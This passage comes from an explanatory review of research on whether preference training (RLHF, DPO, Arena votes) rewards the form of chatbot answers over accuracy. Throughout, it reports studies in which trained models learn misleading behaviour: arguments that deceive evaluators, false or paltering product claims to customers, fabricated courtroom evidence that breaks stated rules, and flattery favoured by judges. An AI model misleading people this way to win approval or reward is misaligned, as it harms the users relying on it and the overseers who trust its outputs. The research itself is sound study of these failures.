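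Wen and colleagues seemed to have found a chatbot that had learned to look right without being right more often, as the middle version predicts. They also said they had found it "under a standard RLHF pipeline", and others have disputed that part of their claim.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found two problems in its code. First, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the chatbot's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Second, the code cut each story the chatbot received during training to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked enough information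 to settle the question.

A chatbot in that position can learn to argue better for whichever answer it gives, but it can't learn to find the right one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. They also noticed that each trained chatbot favoured a single letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98 per cent of the time.

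Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't take in such long texts, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the chatbot reason before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to include a mark showing whether each quotation matched the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training (their appendix gives 36 to 70 per cent). When they kept the new model and instructions but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But even without the full story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions must explain that change. They didn't have the computing time to find out which.

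The original team replied that the limits were deliberate. They had wanted a flawed judge, because people with little time can't check a long text against every answer, and the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. They pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception. They also said that cutting off long texts is common in widely used training software, and that companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories may still have to do it.

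Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier study had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They add that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. This is nearly right, except that a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs and omits the story. The table also omits the story from the chatbot's inputs, even though the chatbot saw part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

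Chandna and colleagues have the better case on whether this was standard RLHF, because a developer who wanted correct answers about a story would let the chatbot read it. But the experiment still shows what can happen when the reward can't detect errors, and it is more worrying than the re-analysis suggests because the human evaluators did have the passage. The chatbot had learned to write arguments for a reward model that couldn't check its quotations, and the same arguments then persuaded people who could check them, at least when they had only three minutes.

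The re-analysis has its own limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. For programming, they mainly inspected the code and data, and found that training had cut off the problem description in about 30 per cent of cases. Their chatbot was still wrong 28 per cent of the time after training, and because they used no human evaluators, nobody knows whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. They don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed products trained on users' ratings.

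### A shopper who can see only the price

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a judge who can't check the chatbot's answers. In their simulated shop, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The customer wants a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone, but can see only the prices. The chatbot has a list of the products' features, some of which may be missing. RLHF had trained the chatbot for immediate customer satisfaction, so a customer could reward it for saying that a cheap phone had 5G before discovering that the claim was false.

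The researchers looked at what the chatbot said about the cheapest product. Before RLHF, a chatbot built on Llama 3 claimed that the product had the desired feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where its list showed that the product lacked it, and in 20.9 per cent of cases where the list left it blank. After RLHF, these figures rose to 67.9 and 84.5 per cent. Accuracy improved only when the product did have the feature, which was what the customer wanted to hear. The chatbot said so in 97.8 per cent of those cases, up from 87.5 per cent.

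Liang and colleagues also asked the model about the features in a multiple-choice format and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. These beliefs changed much less than the claims it made to customers. To measure the gap, they defined a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly, or if they always reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. It is 1 if the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs. RLHF raised it by about 0.29.

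Researchers can use the index to compare chatbots, whereas the philosophical charge of soft bullshit applies to all of them. A chatbot whose claims follow its own estimates gets a low score, even if the estimates are wrong. Someone who thinks chatbots have no beliefs can reject this interpretation of the score, but would still have to explain why one way of asking the question gets a more accurate answer than the other.

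More than 80 per cent of the trained chatbot's replies received the highest satisfaction rating, yet some of the language that became more common was bad for customers. The worst kind was paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. The average harm it did to a customer's purchase nearly doubled after RLHF.

The same training had much weaker effects outside the shop. Four kinds of misleading language, including paltering and vague qualifiers, increased by 27 to 58 per cent in the shop, but only by about 4 to 10 per cent in tests on other advice and on politics. An LLM judge identified this language, and human raters often disagreed about what counted as it. The figures for false claims about features are more reliable because the researchers could check those claims against the list.

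### Training to persuade

Persuasion is an even worse reward for accuracy than approval, since it measures only whether the listener's mind has changed. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion as a reward using criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small version of Alibaba's model Qwen3 played the prosecutor, drawing on a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three speeches. The reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for following the required format.

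In the harder version, the juror began with a 10 per cent chance of convicting. Before training, the smaller of two prosecutor models raised this by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 steps of training, it raised it by 86 points, to about 96 per cent. Over the same period, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, the prosecutors also invented more when the researchers had them sell a house or give nutrition advice, neither of which was part of the training.

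Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials to see which tactics were associated with large changes in the juror's view, after allowing for the strength of each case. False information, misrepresentation of the evidence and direct pressure on the juror were among the most effective. But logical argument was also associated with larger changes, so the prosecutor could have raised its reward honestly. The reward did not favor honest tactics over dishonest ones that worked as well or better.

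Telling the prosecutor which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. It sometimes noted the rules in its written reasoning and then broke them in its speech. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications. When the researchers asked whether a fabricated claim was accurate, later versions of the model accepted it more often than earlier ones. In the simulated shop, training had reduced the model's willingness to report the truth more than its ability to estimate it, but here the model seems to have lost some of the knowledge as well.

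This is an extreme case, since no developer would reward a general chatbot only for changing minds. A human jury also might not respond as the model did. The experiment is relevant to chatbots that companies train to sell or negotiate, because their reward may be similar.

### Learning style from correct answers

A model can learn form at the expense of accuracy even when every preferred answer is correct. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) set out to update Llama 3.1's knowledge of about 8,800 facts that had changed over time. A question might ask who runs a company now, or who ran it ten years ago. After they trained the model on texts containing the old and new facts, it answered 88.5 per cent of the questions correctly. They then tried to improve on this with ordinary DPO, using the reference answer as the preferred answer in each pair and the model's own answer as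 the rejected one.

Such pairs are meant to suppress the model's mistakes, but in this case 85 per cent of its own answers were factually correct and differed from the reference answer only in style, such as length and wording. DPO made these correct answers less likely along with their style, and accuracy fell to 73.8 per cent.

The model learned style because it was the most consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers, even though no judge had expressed a liking for any style. Nearly every pair reinforced the same change in wording, while a factual correction applied to only one fact. A tidy layout has the same advantage over factual corrections when a chatbot trains on approval, because it applies to answers on many subjects.

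Yamamoto and Kawahara corrected the problem without rewriting any answers. An LLM judge first checked whether each rejected answer was factually wrong. If it was, training went ahead as usual. If the two answers differed only in style, the researchers swapped them, so that the model's own answer became the preferred one. They gave each swapped pair the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs with a factual error. Suppose that 15 pairs in 100 contain an error. Each of the other 85 then counts for 15/85, or about 0.18. The 15 ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total weight of 15, and the 85 swapped pairs push it back with a total weight of 15. The two effects cancel out at the start of training, leaving mainly the factual corrections.

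With this change, accuracy rose to 98.2 per cent instead of falling. Two other models showed the same pattern. The gain was smaller on multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer from memory, about the same collection of stories that Wen and colleagues had used. Accuracy on these rose from 56.2 to 59.2 per cent at best, while ordinary DPO at its best made almost no difference. A method that equalised only the length of the answers reached 57.3 per cent, so length was only part of the problem. The large gain on changing facts comes from a single training run per method, and an LLM judge marked the answers.

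### Whether anyone checks the content

These experiments suggest that training on approval teaches form mainly when the judge can't check the content. The customer in the simulated shop had no list of features, and the reward model in the reading task had no story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the story, the same general method taught the chatbot to answer correctly. Yamamoto and Kawahara's result is also consistent with this, because the damage came from rejecting answers before anyone had checked whether they were wrong.

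Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this. They trained the same models again, but rewarded them only for choosing the correct answer or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the models misled evaluators much less than after training on the imperfect rewards. The chatbot's responses to the reading questions were less useful, though, because the reward had ignored its arguments. These were so unconvincing that evaluators often said they were unsure, even though the chatbot was right more often.

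A judge's ability to check claims is not enough if nobody tells it to check them. In the Old Bailey experiment, Wei and colleagues used the same Qwen model as the juror and as an auditor that searched the speeches for dishonest tactics. The model could pick out invented claims when it was the auditor, but as the juror it became more likely to convict when the speeches contained them. A labeller asked only which of two answers is better may be in much the same position as the juror.

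Wei and colleagues then deducted 0.3 points from the reward for each kind of dishonest tactic the auditor found. After 200 steps, the prosecutors used fewer than half as many such tactics as before training. They were also less persuasive than the prosecutors trained without a penalty, as one would expect if some of the earlier success had depended on dishonesty. Pressure on the juror was easier to eliminate than false or distorted evidence. The best balance between honesty and persuasiveness came from first training the prosecutor on honest speeches by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then applying the penalty.

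Additional training to recognise its own fabricated claims had much less effect on the prosecutor. It became almost perfect at identifying them when asked, but it used nearly as many dishonest tactics in its speeches as a prosecutor without that training. The reward still depended only on the juror's change of mind, so the prosecutor gained nothing by leaving out a claim it could recognise as false.

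Nearly all of these experiments used models with between four and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the 405 billion in the Llama model that Lambert used in his examples. A larger model might find correct answers more easily, which would make accuracy an easier way to earn approval, but it might also write more convincing wrong answers.

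## What people and automatic judges reward

Zhang and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn a preference for lists from its judge, but they had planted that preference in the judge. Other researchers have used rewritten pairs of answers and records of users' votes to measure what judges favour without such interference. People mostly choose the shorter answer in rewritten pairs, but the longer one when they vote on ordinary chatbot answers.

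### Pairs that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features common in chatbot answers: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. In one of their examples, the plain answer is that exercise helps keep blood pressure and body weight healthy, while the version with jargon is that it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

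GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it with more of one feature, and then revised that rewrite to take the feature out. To isolate the feature, the researchers compared the two revised versions with each other rather than with the original answer. GPT-4o might also change the wording or drop a detail whenever it revises, and this tendency should affect both revised versions.

The separation isn't perfect. The sample answer for length adds content as well as padding, since it mentions jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone. Vagueness is also partly a matter of content, because a vague answer makes different claims from a specific one.

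For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Most of the judges were paid online workers, who had to explain every choice in writing. The vagueness questions were about language processing research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, and they knew what the experiment was about.

Four reward models given the same pairs disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time, but people chose it only 33.7 per cent of the time. The reward models favoured jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, and people favoured it 20.9 per cent of the time. People favoured lists about as often as the reward models did, which was 89.5 per cent of the time.

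On average across the five features, reward models tended to choose answers with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose answers with less of it (−0.12). A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

LLM judges and people differed most on flattery. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. The questions invited agreement with an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques, so the result doesn't show how the same judges would treat a reply that endorses a factual mistake, the case Shapira and colleagues tested.

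People often disagreed with one another too. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three human judges agreed on about 57 per cent of the vagueness pairs, but on only 22 per cent of the sycophancy pairs and 16 per cent of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25 per cent of the time, or somewhat less if they could also call a tie, as these judges could. For length and sycophancy, the human majority often depended on one person's vote, so even an ideal judge would have disagreed with it fairly often. The even split on sycophancy may also mean that people were indifferent. But noise in the human judgements can't explain why the LLM judges favoured flattery so heavily.

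An LLM judge's preferences may also be a poor guide to other qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared such preferences with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests that measure alignment more concretely, and found no correlation.

### Where reward models get the preference

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time, although people chose the answer with jargon in just 20.9 per cent of the rewritten pairs.

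The difference probably arises because technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, while in a rewritten pair they only replace plain words with the same meaning. A reward model trained only on ordinary answers has little chance to learn that jargon without expertise doesn't make an answer better.

The researchers tried to train the reward models not to favour an answer just because it had a given feature. For each feature, they took between 500 and 1,000 training pairs in which neither answer had it, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and retrained the models with that answer still losing. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

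| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% range for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

With only 100 pairs per feature, the improvements for vagueness and jargon are the only changes in disagreement that are unlikely to be due to chance. The retrained models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

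Retraining slightly increased the disagreement between the reward models and people over sycophancy, because the models already chose the flattering version less often than people did and afterwards chose it even less. This is worse only if people's choices are the standard, and a reward model that chooses flattering answers less often than people do may well be the better judge.

### Votes on Arena

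Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes Wen and colleagues used in their reading task, is now called Arena. It has collected far more judgements than any experiment with rewritten pairs, and its users ask their own questions. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the public ranking only if the user cast it before learning which models wrote the answers. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model, and developers use the same formula to train reward models.

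In August 2024 the site's operators added an adjustment called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It puts an extra term in the formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + c × d)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of the two models, d is the difference between their answers in some feature such as length, and c is the weight of that feature. The calculation finds the scores and weights that best fit the votes. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer than its opponent's, the weight on length accounts for those wins and the model's score drops.

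For each feature, such as length, the adjustment divides the difference between the two answers by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 0.33. The adjustment then puts all the features on a common scale.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

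After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The models at the very top hardly moved, so style did not fully explain the rankings.

Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every other tone except mildly negative. They lost narrowly to very negative answers, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A calm, factual manner seems to be a handicap, though friendlier models may also have been better in ways the calculation didn't account for.

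Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental was among the models whose rank fell after this adjustment. Willison (2025), a software developer, reprints on his blog a statement in which Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that developers may tune their models to a single ranking without improving them in ways that matter. Arena's policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives developers the means to do this by letting them test several unreleased versions of a model and receive conversation data to help improve them.

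Factors unrelated to either answer also influence votes. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its chats with a single model into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users in these comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases.

### How much accuracy is worth in votes

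Style control has no measure of quality apart from the votes, a weakness that LMSYS acknowledged. Writing out the steps of a problem makes an answer longer but can also make it better, so a large weight on length could mean either that voters like padding or that longer answers tend to be more accurate.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, scored the accuracy of chatbot answers from 128,317 Arena votes. The votes covered 105 models and were on English questions from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. The researchers told a language model, GLM 5.2, to score each answer from 0 to 10 and to ignore its style, length and helpfulness. A 10 means that every claim that can be checked is correct, a 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means that the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up.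 One answer scored 0 because the chatbot claimed to have watched a video, which it couldn't do, and made up the time at which a player came up to bat.

The researchers then estimated how much accuracy and each of thirteen style features contributed to votes. Their method accounts for other persistent differences between models, so a layout doesn't look popular just because a generally popular model often uses it.

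Accuracy mattered most, but mainly at the low end of the scale. When two answers are otherwise alike, an average voter chooses a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57 per cent of the time, but chooses one scored 7 over one scored 3 73 per cent of the time. The voter almost never chooses an answer scored 0. An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60 per cent of the time. Judging from the spread of lengths in the data, that is roughly three times as long.

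The estimates make it possible to set length against accuracy. The extra length adds 0.39 to an answer's appeal, while a score of 7 instead of 10 subtracts 0.29. The long, slightly flawed answer is therefore ahead by 0.10, and

1 / (1 + exp(−0.10)) = 0.52

so it beats the perfect shorter answer about 52 per cent of the time. A score of 3 subtracts 1.3. The longer answer is then behind by 0.91 and wins only about 29 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives the chance of beating a perfect answer at other scores.

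| Accuracy score | Chance of beating a perfect answer of the same length | Chance if one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 47% | 56% |
| 7 | 43% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 47% |
| 3 | 21% | 29% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |

This fits the middle version of the claim fairly well and the strong version badly. Form can outweigh a minor error, but an answer with a serious error usually loses, however long it is. We can't tell from the votes whether people notice minor errors and forgive them or simply miss them. Either way, a reward model trained on such votes would learn to penalize small errors only slightly.

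Some of the 0.39 may be a fair reward for completeness rather than a bias toward length. The accuracy score measures only whether an answer's claims are correct, so a short answer can score 10 while leaving out half of what the user needed.

Other features of form had small effects on the average voter. The effect was 0.16 for a table, 0.10 for emojis, and 0.03 or less for headings and additional lists. Tentative language had an effect of −0.10, which slightly favours answers that sound confident. But users disagree strongly about some of these features. An answer with a table beats one without 54 per cent of the time, yet 42 per cent of users prefer answers without tables, and 46 per cent dislike emojis. Users disagree much less about length, with only 9 per cent preferring shorter answers.

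People also differ in how much they care about accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that accuracy has no influence on the votes of 16 per cent of users, assuming that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10 per cent of users mildly prefer the less accurate answer fitted the data about as well.

The calculation fitted the votes even better when it sorted users into three groups. In that version, 35 per cent of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48 per cent give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17 per cent give it more than five times the average. If this is right, much of the reward for accuracy comes from that 17 per cent.

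The penalty for inaccuracy also depends on the question. On questions whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted, the penalty is only a little more than half what it is on an average question, and a perfect answer beats one scored 7 just 54 per cent of the time.

In a further test, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four plain instructions describing the tastes of each of 100 simulated users, such as a request for tables or concise answers. They predicted that users would prefer the tailored answer to an ordinary one 68 per cent of the time. Links, emojis, tables and length accounted for nearly all of the gain, and changes in accuracy for very little. Links alone accounted for 42 per cent of the gain, but the calculation counts links whether or not they work. No real users voted on these answers, so the result is only a prediction from past votes. It suggests that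 a company could please its users a good deal more without making its chatbot any more accurate, though tables would be a real improvement for someone who finds them easier to read.

The accuracy scores are the weakest part of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample of 1,400 comparisons and agreed with GLM on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high in an estimated 81 per cent of cases, but it put only 46 per cent of GLM's middling answers in the same group. Random scoring mistakes would hide part of the connection between accuracy and votes, so voters may care about accuracy more than estimated. The disagreements were not significantly related to length, tables or emojis, but both models could still score well-presented errors too highly.

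The votes also come from people who chose to visit Arena and vote, and they concern models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer errors, so if voters' tastes have stayed the same, more of today's comparisons will be between answers near the top of the accuracy scale, where accuracy decides few votes and length matters relatively more.

### Why people reject padding but vote for length

People chose the longer version in only about a third of the rewritten pairs, while Arena voters preferred longer answers. The most likely explanation is that the extra words added less in the rewritten pairs. GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else, so most of what it added was padding. On Arena, a longer answer comes from a different model or a different attempt, and may contain an extra example, a warning or a worked solution, which people can reasonably prefer even if they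 dislike padding.

The paid workers also had to read closely and justify each choice, on questions that other people had asked. Arena users ask their own questions, so they know best what they wanted, but they can vote after only a glance. A hurried reader might take length as a sign of thoroughness, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether users did this or valued the detail.

The two sources also disagree about lists, in the opposite direction. People chose the more structured version in nearly nine out of ten rewritten pairs, but lists had almost no effect on Arena votes after adjusting for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when it is the only difference between two answers. Arena answers also differ in what they say, so a list may decide the vote only when little else does. The measures differ too, because the Arena calculations count lists,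 and going from ten lists to twenty probably helps a reader less than breaking up a solid paragraph for the first time.

Rewritten pairs are therefore better evidence than votes of what a feature does by itself, but votes better show what a chatbot would learn from its users. If longer answers usually win because they contain more, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even when they contain nothing extra. This may explain why the reward models gave padded answers higher scores.

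### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are the feature of form most closely tied to accuracy, because they show readers where to check a claim, but they can also impress readers who never check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. Users of a special section of Arena cast 12,652 votes on 13 models between 18 March and 8 May 2025.

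Using the same kind of calculation as style control, the researchers found a weight of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. Length mattered less than half as much when users wanted to look up a single fact. Users also favoured answers that cited programming sites, blogs and social media, and were less keen on those that cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of the losing answers, the researchers suggest this is because Wikipedia articles are often long and only loosely related to the question, and can be out of date when someone asks about recent news.

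To check whether the citations supported their claims, the researchers had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into separate claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, so there is no sign that voters noticed them and marked the answer down.

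This is some of the best evidence of format bias in real votes, because an irrelevant citation doesn't support the claim but is associated with almost the same gain in votes as a relevant one. But this is only a correlation. Answers that make more claims have room for more citations of every kind, so users may have been rewarding the claims. "Irrelevant" also includes citations to pages that cover a related subject or don't quite support the chatbot's conclusion, and a user who opened one could still find it helpful.

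Miroyan and colleagues also checked whether users were voting carelessly. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. When neither side called a tie, the experts agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Users were clearly responding to something in the answers, though not necessarily to accuracy.

### Researchers who could check the sources

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that researchers judged citations quite differently. They analysed two collections of scientific questions in which the judges had access to the cited sources. SciArena contains 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, while ResearchQA supplied only 169 usable comparisons, by a pool of 31 judges with doctoral training.

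Instead of simply counting citations, Hou and colleagues also measured how evenly an answer spread them over different sources. If pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i, then

diversity = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

An answer has a diversity of 0 if it cites one paper ten times, and 2 if it cites four papers once each. The calculation also accounted for the two answers' lengths and how much content was unique to each.

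The researchers judging the answers preferred fewer but more diverse citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points in SciArena and 6.5 points in ResearchQA. The same increase in citation diversity raised it by 1.8 points in SciArena and 11.7 points in ResearchQA.

In ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues also counted mismatches between the numbered citations in the text and the reference list at the end, such as a number with no entry. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. A reader can spot a mismatch without opening any source, so the penalty shows that the judges read the references, but not that they checked whether the references supported the claims.

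The conflict with Search Arena arises partly because the studies measured different things. Miroyan and colleagues counted the sources an answer cited but did not separately measure their diversity. Answers with more citations in their data would often have had more varied sources, which the scientific judges also liked. When Hou and colleagues hold diversity fixed, extra citations are more likely to be repeated references to the same few papers. Someone could, without contradiction, prefer an answer that cites eight papers to one that cites two, and prefer citing each of the eight once to citing each five times.

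The judges and their tasks also differed. Scientists use citations in their work and know what a good reference list looks like. The answers they compared all had citations, and in SciArena both models had received the same documents to work from. Visitors to Search Arena asked about anything from markets to health, and many may have taken a row of links as a sign that an answer was well researched. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in search, and it made the unadjusted ranking the default there while it studied why.

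Neither study gave human judges answers that differed only in their citations, so neither can show that citations caused the votes. They do suggest that expertise and access to the sources make a judge harder to impress, but they can't separate the two effects.

Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four LLM judges, which couldn't open the sources. In ResearchQA, these judges did not strongly penalise mismatched references, and three of the four favoured longer answers. The exception, Skywork-Critic, was the only one trained specifically as a reward model, which suggests that automatic judges don't inevitably favour length.

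The researchers then altered the reference lists but left the text of the answers unchanged. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones, or scrambling the words in the titles, reduced the judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to a different paper, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the change was significant for just two of the four judges. The list still looked like a proper one after the swap, although a reader who tried to check a claim would find the swapped addresses at least as troublesome as a wrong year.

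## Tests that change the question

Suppose an experimenter asks a chatbot, "Can I freeze eggs in their shells?" and it correctly says no. The experimenter could then ask what happens to an egg kept in its shell at minus 18 degrees Celsius. The advice should stay the same despite the new wording. The experimenter could also ask, "Can I freeze eggs out of their shells?", which is worded almost identically to the original question but has the opposite answer. A chatbot that changes its advice in the first case, or repeats it in the second, is responding to the question's wording rather than its meaning.

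Such tests address the strong version of the claim more directly than votes do, because a chatbot that produced only the form of an answer should do well on familiar-looking questions and badly on altered ones. But a chatbot could also fail because it misread the altered word, understood it but reasoned badly, or took it for a slip and answered the question it thought the user meant. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models and their safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against inferring a cause from a symptom alone. A good test therefore needs a comparison for which these explanations predict different results.

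### Familiar grammar, wrong words

A language model should answer "France" when someone asks, "Where is Paris located?" In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which copies the grammatical pattern of the first question but means nothing. They suspected that models learn to associate certain grammatical patterns with topics and answer from the pattern.

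The model might also just connect Paris with France in any sentence. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 sentences about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each subject area its own grammatical pattern. One sentence said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on these sentences, then tested each one using both the usual pattern for a subject and a pattern borrowed from another subject. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, gave the expected answer at these rates:

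| Wording of the test sentence | Usual pattern for the subject | Pattern borrowed from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

A model that had only memorised the pairs would have done equally well with a borrowed pattern, so memory can't explain the fall from 94 to 40 per cent. The model also kept giving the expected answer when antonyms had changed the meaning of the sentence, which is good evidence that it was relying on grammar. But in this experiment, at least, it rarely did so when random words made the sentence as garbled as the one about Paris.

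The training also made grammar unusually informative. "A fundamental association" could mean almost anything, so the grammatical pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the researchers wanted. The experiment shows that a model will use grammar as a clue when it has few others, but in most real questions people state what they want to know.

Shaib and colleagues therefore tested existing models too, on tasks such as deciding whether a message is positive or negative. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69 per cent with patterns they classed as familiar and 36 per cent with the others. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 85 and 48 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 per cent with both.

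These drops are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar otherwise. Any model that is sensitive to wording, for whatever reason, would probably do worse on close variants of instructions it had already failed on. The researchers could confirm training on these tasks only for OLMo 2, and they call their results for the other models "speculative". They did not test any reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

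They also found that the wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. OLMo 2 refused 40 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5 per cent when the researchers put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises before each one. The exercises contained no refusals, so the model may have learned that such instructions always get an answer. But the instruction asked for a question and an explanation, so it changed the task as well as the wording. An instruction from a set of mathematics exercises raised refusals to 48 per cent when placed before the request and 65 per cent when placed after it.

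### Questions that have no answer

Some questions look ordinary but can't be answered as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give the dog. The question calls for a number, but the owner hasn't said how much the dog weighs, so a good reply is to ask.

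Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 question sets, which include more than 35,000 questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer directly. Some lack a necessary detail, and others assume something untrue. The rest have answers that nobody knows, that depend on opinion, or that may have changed since the model was trained. The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem with the question. A small Llama model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

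In one test, 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 abstained almost perfectly on a set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Averaged over all the questions, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was hardly better at abstaining than the version with 8 billion.

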